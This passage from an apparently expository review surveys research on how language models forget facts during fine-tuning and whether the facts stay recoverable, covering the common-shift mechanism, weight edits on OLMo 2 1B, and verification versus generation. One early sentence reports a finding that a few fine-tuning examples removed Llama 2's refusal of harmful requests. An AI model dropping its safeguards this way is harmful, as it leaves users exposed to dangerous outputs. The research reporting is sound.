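The recovery test doesn't show how easily a developer could regain access in practice, because it involved retraining on half of the old questions, which is a lot of replay. Freezing the network's lowest layers during the new training needs no old data, but it raised the final score on the old questions only from 11% to 44%. Most of the knowledge that the recovery test found was therefore still out of reach.

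Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary chat models. Ten training examples that gave Llama 2 a new, fully obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. But refusing is a general habit, which may be much easier to restore than thousands of separate facts.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, looked for forgetting in the model's internal connections. They identified the connections between parts of the network that matter most for recalling a set of facts, which they call a "knowledge circuit". For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, they kept 8,000 of about 32,000 connections, enough to reproduce more than 70% of the full model's performance. As the model learned new invented biographies, more than 60% of the connections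 in the circuit changed. Periodically replaying some of the old biographies reactivated parts of the circuit and reduced forgetting.

Ou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still reactivate facts it seemed to have forgotten. The evidence is weak because replay trains the model on old facts again, and the network might rebuild a similar circuit only because that is how it learns biographies. A stronger experiment would replay facts about some people and examine the circuit for others, much as Zheng and colleagues divided their questions.

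*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) supports the general picture by showing the same order of events with the rules of an artificial grammar instead of facts. The researchers knew the grammar's hidden structure exactly. They trained models on the full grammar, then deleted some of its rules and fine-tuned the models on sequences from the rest. The models soon stopped producing the deleted patterns, but their internal representations and their ability to use the old structure for prediction deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

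### Probability that outlasts the answer

In all these studies, the models had learned the old facts thoroughly. O'Neill and colleagues instead looked for traces of facts that a model had learned late and briefly, in the runs that taught it twenty facts one after another. For each fact, they tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence and calculated the share of its original gain that the model kept, much as Chang and colleagues did for their forgetting curves. They left out facts whose sentence had initially gained less than 0.05 in log-probability.

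In three runs with repeated statements as training text, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 of 57 cases (19 earlier facts per run) after training on the twentieth. In those 54 cases, the median share of the gain kept was 69%. Evidently, a newer statement can replace an older one in the model's answers even when the older one keeps most of its gain. The 69% is close to the share of wrong answers that contained material from later facts (225 of 327, or 68.8%) only by coincidence.

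It is less clear what the weights had kept. The standard sentence contains an invented name such as Zorvathine. Some of the gain on that sentence may come from the model learning to spell the name, and some from getting used to such odd sentences. Unlike Banaei and colleagues' measure, the share kept does not subtract the gain on similar unseen text. O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence for lost access indirect and acknowledge that they did not show that the forgotten facts could be recovered.

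A trace could also help a model regain a fact without protecting the fact from being forgotten. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment on terms from an ontology, a standardised vocabulary. During fine-tuning, the model began to answer correctly on a few terms outside the training data, and the original model had already shown some latent knowledge of most of them. But latent knowledge did not prevent the model from losing answers it already got right. Whether it kept them depended mainly on whether the training reinforced them.

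### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose access to many facts at once and then regain it. Zucchet is one of the authors. They start from a small network in which each fact pairs a key, which stands for the question, with a value, which stands for the answer. A key is a direction in a space of d dimensions:

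kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

Here kᵢ is the key of fact i, μ is a unit vector shared by all facts, and eᵢ is a random unit vector specific to fact i. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about birthplaces, for example, are alike apart from the name. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α.

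The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁, which gives a hidden state hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. It then normalises this state, scaling it to a fixed length without changing its direction. A second matrix, W₂, turns the result into a score for each possible answer. Language models also normalise their hidden states, including just before they choose the next token.

The network first learns two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers come from different halves of a small, randomly split vocabulary. It then trains only on new facts whose answers come from B's half.

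At first, the network spreads its guesses about the new facts over both halves. All of them therefore produce partly the same error, which training corrects by making every answer in B's half more probable. Each correction changes W₁ along the new fact's key, and since all keys overlap by about α, it also moves the hidden state of every old fact:

rate of change of hₐ ≈ −α × δ

In this equation, hₐ is the hidden state of an old fact, and δ is the average slope of the loss with respect to the hidden states of the new facts. The minus sign means the state moves in the direction that lowers the loss on the new facts. Only hₐ differs between old facts, so all the old states move together. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

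With α at 0.5 and 128 new facts, as in the main simulation, an error shared by all the new facts affects every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while an error specific to one fact affects that fact's state with a weight of only 1/128. The network therefore learns which half the new answers come from long before it learns which person goes with which answer.

When the network got an A fact wrong, it usually gave an answer from the other half. At the worst point it recalled only 17% of the A facts, but for 93% of them it still ranked the right answer above all others from A's half. So most of the facts were still stored but out of reach, and the network would have answered them correctly on a test that offered only answers from A's half.

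### Why the shift reverses

Normalisation first strengthens the common shift and later removes it. While the shift is present, a larger one leaves less of the individual part of a hidden state, which distinguishes one fact from another. If the individual part and the shift both have size 1, normalisation reduces the individual part to 71% of its original size. If the shift grows to 3, the individual part falls to 32%.

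Early in training this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right ones, the shift drowns those out as well, so training begins to shrink it. In symbols, the size s of the shift changes at the rate

ds/dt = α√d × σ × (σ × γ_shared − s × γ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here t is training time and σ is the size of the individual part of a new fact's hidden state. γ_shared is the average, over the new facts, of how strongly the shared direction favours the right answer over the network's current guesses, and γ_own is the same average for the individual parts. Everything outside the first pair of brackets is positive, so the sign of the expression inside them determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

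At the start, γ_shared is positive and the shift grows. Soon the network's guesses are all in the right half, and γ_shared falls almost to zero. The individual parts are still wrong, so γ_own is negative, and subtracting it makes the shift grow further. When the network learns the individual facts, γ_own becomes positive and the shift shrinks. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α × γ_shared. Nothing then reduces the shift, and in the simulations the A facts never recovered.

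Even with normalisation, the recovery is partial, for two reasons. The force driving it fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The new training also biases the matrix W₂ towards the new half of the vocabulary, and nothing reverses that bias. Keeping W₂ fixed during the new training raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Erosion comes from the small changes that each old fact receives, in addition to the common shift, from new facts whose individual keys resemble its own. These changes differ from one fact to the next, and nothing in the equations reverses them. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

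Preventing the collapse therefore doesn't prevent erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked every update along the shared direction, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the A facts, compared with 51% without the block. Replay also had little lasting effect on facts it did not include. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. A developer who checks a model soon after an update could easily overestimate how well a small amount of replay protects old facts.

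### The same pattern in a small transformer

Palit and colleagues next tested the explanation in a transformer, the design behind current language models. They first trained the eight-layer model on facts about 4,000 invented people. The answers, such as cities and employers, came from one set for half of the people and from a second set for the other half. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second set.

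Recall of the first group fell to 12%, partly recovered although these people never reappeared in training, and then declined more slowly. At the lowest point, the right answer still ranked first within its own set for 86% of the old facts. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing.

To test what caused the collapse, Palit and colleagues measured how the score of each possible answer had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged this change over the old facts of each type, such as birthplaces, and subtracted the average from the scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This is strong evidence that a shift shared by facts of the same type caused the collapse, because the subtraction used no information about which answer was right for which person.

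The length of the collapse depended on how quickly the model learned the new facts. The lowest point came between steps 34 and 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, the collapse was shallower, and old facts began to return only after the model had learned 89% of the new ones. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the harm they do may be temporary.

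This first transformer had no feed-forward layers. A version with them fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%, and subtracting the average change raised the lowest score to 99%. The feed-forward layers accounted for about half of the shift, and the parts of the attention layers that write information into the hidden states accounted for most of the rest. The parts that determine where attention goes accounted for 3%. That small share agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns stay stable, but the changes in the parts of the model that store facts now look partly reversible.

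This explanation may not fully account for the earlier collapses. It applies only if the new answers are concentrated in one part of the range, and the published descriptions of the earlier biography experiments do not mention such a restriction. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment described by Zheng and colleagues. In the earlier study, however, the model may also have lost some of its general ability to answer questions.

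### Removing one direction from OLMo 2 1B

An ordinary language model has learned far more varied facts, in far more varied wordings. Palit and colleagues therefore fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked 422 real facts, such as where companies have their headquarters. The model got 87% of them right before fine-tuning. In one set of runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages. In another, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

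Before it collapsed, accuracy on the old facts rose to about 93%, although the new training included none of them. For nearly all the facts the model had been getting wrong, it already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but it ranked some continuation that was not an answer even higher. Training on short factual documents corrected that.

With the invented people, accuracy on the old facts fell to 28%, recovered somewhat as the model learned the new facts, and then gradually fell again. With the real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

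Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the answer can be guessed from the name. A car's name is a clue to its maker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, and training creates no pressure to reverse the shift. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the model has to learn each fact separately. If this is right, the regularities that help a model generalise about new facts may also keep the old ones out of reach. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, including the kinds of answer they require, and the experiment used only one pretrained model.

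The averaging method from the small transformer doesn't work here, because people ask about the old facts in too many different ways. Palit and colleagues edited the weights instead. The change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each responding to one direction in the input and producing output along one direction. If all the new facts push the old ones the same way, most of that push should be in the largest piece. The team removed the largest piece from the change to each of 112 matrices, tested the edited model, then put the pieces back before training continued.

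| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after the edit | New facts, as trained | New facts, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random piece of the same size changed nothing. With the real products, the edit recovered about three-quarters of the loss at step 400, so most of those facts had not eroded, even though training alone never brought them back. With the invented people, the edit recovered 83% of the loss at step 80 and 65% at step 400, which is consistent with slow erosion in addition to the shift.

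The edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with the unedited model at the point in training when both recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. A harder comparison would be to shrink the whole weight change until the model recalled equally few new facts, since that also undoes part of the fine-tuning but doesn't single out a direction.

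The edit isn't yet practical as a repair because it needs the weights from before the update and removes a good part of the new knowledge. Also, the model had learned the old facts in pretraining, probably from many texts. A late fact that the model has seen only a few times has a weaker link, which might erode much sooner.

### Facts that frontier models encode but cannot recall

Changing the prompt is the only one of the five tests that outsiders can easily run on commercial models. O'Neill and colleagues and Palit and colleagues both cite work by Kotha and colleagues in which models regained lost abilities when the prompt looked less like the fine-tuning data. The test of Wikipedia facts by Calderon and colleagues is based on the related idea that a model should recall a fact most easily in the setting where the fact first appeared in its training.

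For each question q, they collected eight responses and calculated

g(q) = right responses / (right responses + wrong responses)

A model "encodes" a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two prompts that include the Wikipedia passage (one for the model to complete, the other ending in a question). It "knows" the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. Calderon and colleagues test knowledge with thinking (reasoning before answering) both on and off, but they test encoding only with it off, so that a model can't pass by working out the answer.

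They sort facts into five groups on this basis:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails the encoding test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

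Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% without thinking. With thinking, this fell to 11% to 12%. Small models more often failed to encode a fact at all. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-weight model to 23% in the 27-billion-weight model, while recall failures became more common.

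In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking also made the models more consistent, which counts against the idea that they were just trying a wider variety of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored. This seems the most natural interpretation for facts that don't require a chain of deductions.

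The stricter recall test could by itself produce much of the gap between encoding and recall. If a model passed each of the four knowledge questions 93% of the time and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all four for only 75% of facts. The passage before the answer might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues selected facts that are hard to guess from the context. Neither point explains why thinking works so much better for encoded facts.

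These results show that even the strongest models tested can store a fact and still fail to recall it. They don't show that later training caused these failures. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change over time, and they tested each model only after its training was finished. A model that can't state which band first played at the Boardwalk club may never have been able to. Researchers would have to sort the same facts into these five groups before and after an update to find out how it affects access to them.

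## Whether verification outlasts generation, and why it might

Most tests for lost access ask a model to state a fact, or measure how probable its text has become. Yes/no questions are another way to look for a fact the model no longer states. If the model has stopped naming Hoibalbali as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari but still says yes when asked whether Hoibalbali is the cure, some of the fact may remain in the weights. Davidson and colleagues tracked generation and verification while their eight models trained on something else, and verification lasted longer in all of them.

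### Training on a thousand unrelated sentences

The models had first learned the 150 invented facts. They then trained on about 1,000 sentences from T-REx, a large collection of Wikipedia text matched to entries in a knowledge base. These sentences stated real facts that had nothing to do with the invented ones, and together they were about as long as the 1,500 sentences that had taught the invented facts. To see whether longer training protects a fact, the team made the switch 0, 3, 6 or 12 epochs after acquisition. (An epoch is one pass through the training sentences.)

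The new training was fairly gentle, with each model starting at half or a fifth of its earlier learning rate, which then fell along a cosine curve. Davidson and colleagues chose these rates because they kept the models' replies well formed and hardly changed the scores on control questions about real drugs and diseases. But a reply to a control question, such as one about penicillin, counted as correct if it avoided the invented answer, so stable control scores don't show that the models' general recall was intact.

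Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more gradually and levelled off well above generation. This level was higher in the larger models and in models that had trained for longer on the invented facts before the switch.

The team also tracked the loss on the original sentences. This loss rose as generation fell and kept rising after generation had collapsed, while verification stayed comparatively stable. Developers can therefore use it to see that a model is ceasing to state the facts, but not to tell whether the model still recognises them.

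The learning-rate schedule may partly explain why verification levelled off. A cosine schedule normally brings the learning rate close to zero, so any ability would stop declining towards the end of the run. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss on the original sentences was still rising after verification had levelled off.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. The larger Llama model had a learning rate of 0.4 millionths and the smaller one 1.5 millionths, and the larger Gemma model also had the lower rate in its family. These two larger models may have forgotten less simply because their updates were smaller. The larger Phi-4 model had the higher learning rate but also twice the batch size. Only the two Qwen models used the same learning rate and batch size, so they give the cleanest comparison.

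### Could the models have been guessing?

Guessing alone makes verification seem to last longer than generation, because it scores 50% on verification and nothing on generation. Suppose a model can state 90% of the facts before the switch and 10% afterwards, verifies the facts it can state, and guesses about the rest. By the (1 + k)/2 benchmark, its balanced accuracy on verification falls from 0.95 to 0.55. This is half the drop in generation and ends at a higher level, even though the model has lost both abilities for the same facts.

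The differences in verification between models count against guessing as the full explanation. If generation ends near zero in every model, guessing would put verification at about 0.5 in all of them, regardless of their size or how long they trained on the facts. But the models with better verification may also have kept more of their ability to generate the facts. The proper test is whether verification stays above (1 + k)/2 at each point in training, which is the expected score for a model that can still generate a fraction k of the facts and guesses on the rest. Staying above generation proves little, because guessing alone can produce that result.

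A habit of agreeing is a smaller problem, because it doesn't raise balanced accuracy or scores on the paired questions about whether an answer is correct or incorrect. But if the wrong candidates are so implausible that even a lenient model rejects them, a model could score higher by becoming more willing to accept any answer that sounds vaguely right, without accepting more wrong ones.

### Wrong candidates from the real world

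Davidson and colleagues describe only one kind of wrong candidate for this experiment, which links an invented name to something real, such as Hoibalbali to malaria. For each fact, they asked two questions about the right pair and four about wrong pairs of this kind. They therefore presumably calculated the balanced accuracy in their main results from answers about these pairs.

Accuracy on the wrong pairs (R) stayed close to its original level throughout the new training, so nearly all the change in balanced accuracy must have come from A, the share of right pairs that the models accepted. Balanced accuracy is the average of A and R, so it reflects only half of any change in A. If R stays at 0.95 while A falls from 0.95 to 0.65, balanced accuracy falls only from 0.95 to 0.80.

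As in the acquisition phase, a model could do well on these questions just by associating the strange names with one another. This matters more here because all 150 facts contribute to that general association, so it may fade much more slowly than the link between one drug and one disease.

Swapping answers among the invented facts would distinguish between the two possibilities. For example, a model could learn several invented diseases, each with its own invented drug, and then train on unrelated sentences.

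| Question | Reply if the specific link survives | Reply if only familiarity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Does Hoibalbali cure Blue Striped Axzazari? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Hoibalbali cure malaria? | No | No |
| Does the drug for another invented disease cure Blue Striped Axzazari? | No | Yes |

Only the last question distinguishes a model that has retained the fact from one that only recognises the names. A model that accepts 80% of right pairs and rejects 95% of wrong pairs like the malaria one has a balanced accuracy of 0.875. If it also accepts 70% of swapped pairs, its balanced accuracy on that harder test is only 0.55.

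The existing facts don't suit this test well. There are 150 facts and 25 relations in each of six categories, which works out to one fact per relation, so a swap would often give an answer of the wrong type, such as "Semanticora Bias" as a cure. But the pipeline that generated the data produces four imaginary pairs for each relation. Four diseases and four drugs, for example, would give 4 correct pairs and 12 swapped ones.

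Swapped questions about imaginary cures have no clear right answer, so the test should use relations that allow only one answer, such as a person's birthplace. The test should also run once before the unrelated training begins, because a model might accept swapped pairs from the start.

### Open and multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a similar split in facts that a model had learned during pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and then tested it on general trivia. On a set of facts tested in both formats, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on open questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions. The model also still ranked the first token of the right answer highest about as often as before.

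That last result suggests that the model often began correctly and then went wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the reply. If this share applied to the full 19-point drop, about 15 points would come from format or length and about 4 from other causes. After seeing four example answers, the model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

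Most of this loss therefore comes from how the model worded its answers, which the test marked wrong because it required an exact match. The collapse that Davidson and colleagues report needs a different explanation, because their grader accepted any reply that contained the invented name. A long-winded but correct answer would have passed.

The multiple-choice scores also had an advantage because the fine-tuning itself consisted of multiple-choice questions. Even so, scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell after the same fine-tuning, from 64.8 to 49.0 for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and from 58.7 to 45.9 for a 3-billion-weight one. The Llama model's score fell by only a point and a half.

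*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a smaller example of how much the question format matters. In one comparison, all twelve fine-tuned versions seemed to have lost 3.0 points on commonsense questions. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that restricted the possible answers, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

These studies support the idea that a falling score on open questions can exaggerate forgetting. They are weaker evidence that models can still recognise a particular fact after they can no longer recall it, because much of what the models lost was a way of answering.

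### Fewer outputs to choose from

The most obvious way to verify an answer is to recall the right one and compare. The models in Davidson and colleagues' experiment could do this, since the prompt asked them to reason before giving a verdict. But a model that relied on this method would lose the ability to verify an answer when it lost the ability to generate it. If verification does last longer, the model must have another way to reach its verdict, or verification must withstand more damage than generation can.

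Verification may outlast generation because a verdict is one choice between two words, while a name is a series of choices from a vocabulary of about 100,000 to 262,000 tokens in these eight models. If, after later training, a model still ranks the right choice first 80% of the time at each step, independently, it will give the right verdict 80% of the time but produce a complete four-token name only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

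This predicts a much smaller gap for one-token answers. Nobody has compared short and long names in this experiment, but earlier results suggest that length isn't essential. Zheng and colleagues looked only at the first token of each answer, as did Palit and colleagues in their small transformer, and recall still collapsed in both. The right name can therefore lose to another at the first step, and competition from other names probably matters more than the number of steps.

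Experiments on how models judge text give some support to the idea that fewer competing outputs help. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of five open models matter for judgements such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. They found a small set of shared parts, the "Latent Evaluator", in the middle and late layers. Other parts, mostly near the end, turn the judgement into the required word or number.

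They then took the evaluator's internal activity from a rating prompt where its judgement was positive and copied it into a prompt that would normally lead to a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5 7B, this made the verdict positive at least 99% of the time on three of the five tasks. On a task with three possible labels, the verdict changed less than 5% of the time in the other four models. On a task with two labels, it changed 97% of the time in Gemma 3 27B and half the time in Gemma 3 12B, but only 5% of the time in Qwen2.5 14B. A judgement thus seems to reach the output more easily when there are fewer possible labels, though not in every model, and none of these tasks required recalling facts.

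### One strength and two thresholds

Verification could also outlast generation even if models store a fact the same way for both tasks. Suppose each fact has a single strength, and the model can verify the fact when its strength is above 3 but state it only when its strength is above 6. As the model learns the fact, it can verify it before it can state it. If later training reduces the strength from 8 to 5, the model can no longer state the fact but can still verify it.

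This fits the order in which the models gained and lost the two abilities. It also explains why longer prior training helps, since a fact that starts at 12 can lose more before it drops below 3. If it is right, a model should never state a fact that it fails to verify, except by a lucky guess. Testing this requires results for individual facts, not just averages.

The loss on the original sentences doesn't fit easily with this account. If it measured the strength of the link between the names, verification should eventually have declined as the loss kept rising, yet verification stayed fairly stable. But the loss also depends on the wording of the sentences, so it could keep rising after the link had stopped weakening.

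A better check is to compare verification at two points where the model has the same loss on the facts, once while it is learning them and once while it is forgetting them. If a single memory strength determines both generation and verification, the model should verify the facts about equally well at both points. If it does clearly better while forgetting, it must have kept something that helps it judge the facts but does little to help it produce the text.

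### Do stating and judging use the same parts of a model?

Feldhus and colleagues also removed their evaluator by setting the output of its parts to zero, then tested what the models could still do. In one test, the models completed 300 simple statements such as "The capital of X is", with no candidates to choose from. In another, they judged whether claims from the CREAK dataset were true or false. The table compares the effect of this removal with the average effect of removing the same number of parts at random.

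| Model | Completes facts | After random removal | Judges claims | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.7% → 4.7% | 3.4% | 81.5% → 84.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7% → 5.7% | 11.5% | 78.5% → 47.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.3% → 49.7% | 62.9% | 80.5% → 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62.3% → 54.0% | 53.9% | 87.0% → 81.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.3% → 46.3% | 62.3% | 82.5% → 82.5% | 81.0% |

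Feldhus and colleagues conclude that recall does not depend on the evaluator in the Qwen and Llama models, because random removals hurt recall about as much as removing the evaluator did. This is weak evidence for the two smallest models, where both kinds of removal destroyed nearly all recall and so could not show a difference.

Comparing the two abilities after the same removal is more informative. Qwen2.5 7B could complete almost no facts but judged claims as well as before. Both Gemma models lost more than ten points on recall but at most one on judging. These results are hard to explain if stating and judging depend on all the same parts.

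The other two models don't show this. Llama's recall fell, and its accuracy on the true/false test fell to chance. In Qwen2.5 14B, the two losses were about equal after counting only true/false accuracy above 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Even the three models that fit provide only tentative evidence. The two tests covered different facts, and a model may be able to reject some false claims because they sound implausible. Setting a component to zero is also a much cruder change than the small ones that training makes.

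When Feldhus and colleagues removed three attention heads from Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about medicine, algebra and physics fell by 14 to 18 points. Accuracy at judging claims true or false fell by only 2.5 points, and accuracy at completing facts barely changed (60.3% before and 60.0% after). Multiple choice apparently depends on these heads much more than the other two tasks do. Retention on multiple-choice tests, as in Chen and colleagues' study, is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a model will still answer a yes/no question correctly.

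### The candidate as a cue

A yes/no question also contains information that an open question lacks. To name the drug, a model must start from the disease alone and recall both the association and the spelling of an unusual name. Davidson and colleagues' verification prompt gives the full question and then the proposed answer, so the model can respond to the name in the prompt even if it would no longer produce it.

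This argument has two premises. First, a candidate can reactivate an association that the question alone is too weak to reactivate. Second, the model responds more strongly to the right candidate than to a wrong one. Without the second premise, the model would only be responding to a familiar name, and it would accept swapped candidates as well.

Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder when models had to produce the answer, but not when they chose it from four options. The three wrong options matched the right one in type and theme, so they were harder to rule out than malaria as a disease that Hoibalbali cures. The result fits the first premise and gives some support to the second. However, the study tested finished models, and the options may have helped by letting them work in the easier direction. It doesn't show that a cue can help a model recover a fact that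 later training has weakened.

The argument could be tested with open questions that give part of the answer. An experimenter could ask for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari and add that its name begins with "Hoi". If recall fails for lack of a cue, accuracy should rise a good deal. The experimenter could then give the same hint for a disease whose drug begins differently, to check whether the model has retained the pair or just completes a familiar name. If the hint made the model give the "Hoi" name much more often for both diseases, that would mean it had kept the spelling but lost the fact.

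### When new answers crowd out old ones

The common shift that Palit and colleagues describe suggests another reason verification might outlast generation. Training on new facts can raise the new answers' scores on every old question, so that they outrank the old answers without changing the old answers' order relative to each other. The model might then still judge an old fact correctly if its verdict depends on how the candidate answer compares with other old answers. This is an inference from their results, because they measured only recall and nobody has tested the idea on verification.

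A model gives each possible answer a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. As an invented example, suppose that for the question about Blue Striped Axzazari, Hoibalbali has a score of 10, a drug from another old fact has 6, and an answer from the new training data has 7. The new training then adds 5 to the scores of all new answers.

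| Possible answer | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoibalbali | 10 | 93.6% | 10 | 11.9% |
| Old rival | 6 | 1.7% | 6 | 0.2% |
| New answer | 7 | 4.7% | 12 | 87.9% |

The model now gives the new answer, so a test of generation would count the fact as lost. But Hoibalbali's logit is still 4 higher than the old rival's, so its probability in a choice between just those two is 98.2% both before and after the shift.

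Two of the premises have experimental support. In the small transformer, Palit and colleagues took the scores from before the new training and added only the average change for each type of fact. This produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than in the trained model, where small changes specific to each fact must have pushed many more right answers below the new ones. Palit and colleagues also found that most right answers still ranked first among the old answers, even at the lowest point.

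The experiments with twenty facts also point to this kind of competition. After training on repeated statements, most of the wrong answers about facts that had failed completely contained material from later facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports that after training on varied examples, only 1% of such answers did, but only three facts had failed completely in that case.

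The weakest part of the argument is the remaining premise, that the verdict depends on comparing the candidate with old rivals. A true/false question doesn't list any rivals. If the model accepted a candidate only when its probability among *all* possible answers was high, it would reject Hoibalbali, which has a probability of 11.9%, and verification would fail along with generation. The explanation applies more directly to multiple-choice questions whose options all come from the old facts.

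It also implies that, after the shift, the model should still prefer Hoibalbali to a drug from another old fact but not to an answer from the new data, which scores 2 higher in the example. The other three explanations give no reason for this difference. Hoibalbali's advantage over drugs from other old facts should also shrink over time, because changes specific to each fact accumulate. If Hoibalbali's score falls to 8 and the other drug's rises to 9, the model will fail that comparison too.

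The T-REx sentences state real facts, and the name of a real person or place often gives a clue to the answer. In Palit and colleagues' tests on OLMo 2 1B, training on new facts of this sort left the old ones hidden even after the model had learned all the new ones. The same process could have kept generation low in Davidson and colleagues' models. The edit that removes the largest piece of each weight change would test this directly. If a shared shift hides the invented facts, the edit should restore much of the lost ability to generate them but improve verification much less, since most verdicts would already have been right.

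## What happens to the old answer when a fact changes

Suppose doctors begin to treat Blue Striped Axzazari with a newer drug, Quilbarine (also invented), and a developer trains the model on sentences that name the new drug. The model should now answer "Quilbarine" when asked for a cure. What it should say about Hoibalbali depends on why the answer changed.

### Adding, correcting and superseding

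An addition gives a question another right answer. A correction replaces an answer that was never right. A supersession replaces an answer that was right until something in the world changed.

| Change | Example | Is the old answer right now? | Was it right before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | A second drug also cures the disease | Yes | Yes |
| Correction | The first drug never worked | No | No |
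| Supersession | A country gets a new prime minister | No | Yes |

The same training sentence can describe any of these changes. If a model is trained on "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali" and later on the same sentence with "Quilbarine" instead, the wording doesn't show whether the first drug still works, never worked or has stopped working.

A model could use the kind of relation to work out what happened to the old answer, even if no sentence states it. A disease can have many cures, so a new one may just be added to the old ones. A person has only one birthplace, which never changes, so a new answer, if true, must be a correction. A country has one head of government at a time, so a new name usually means that the previous person has left office.

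### New answers given, old answers still accepted

After their eight models had learned the 150 invented facts, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence, replacing the old answer with a new one. They then trained the models on the rewritten sentences alone, at a constant learning rate half as high as before.

The models switched to the new answers and almost stopped giving the old ones. But when asked whether an old answer was correct, they still tended to reply "yes", and they replied "yes" for the new answer too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and conclude that updates can lead to it.

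The models' accuracy on control questions, such as whether an invented drug cures malaria, hardly changed during the update, so they had not simply started agreeing with everything. But they might still have accepted any pairing of familiar invented names, as they might have in the experiment's earlier phases.

Verification is much less useful for settling disputes when the model accepts both the old and new answers. Suppose Alice proposes the new answer and Bob the old one, and the model accepts new answers 90% of the time and old ones 85% of the time. It would then accept Alice's answer only five percentage points more often than Bob's, whereas an open question would nearly always produce hers. Asking the model to verify an answer worked better than an open question for the 2013 basketball scores, but the open question would work better after an update like this one.

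A standard verification score could miss the problem. If this model also rejects 95% of wrong candidates like the malaria one, its balanced accuracy is 0.925. Its balanced accuracy falls to 0.525, barely better than guessing, when the wrong candidates are the old answers.

### Why a model might accept both

Davidson and colleagues' explanation is that the models were never shown anything that explicitly invalidated the old facts. A fuller version of the argument has three premises.

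A model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 100%. If the first token of "Quilbarine" rises to 90% after "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", all other tokens share the remaining 10%. Training on the new drug therefore pushes the old one out of the model's answers, even if the training text never mentions the old one.

The second premise is that, in verification, the model judges each candidate on its own. The questions about Hoibalbali and Quilbarine are separate prompts, so the probabilities of "True" in the two replies don't have to add up to 100%, and both can be 95%.

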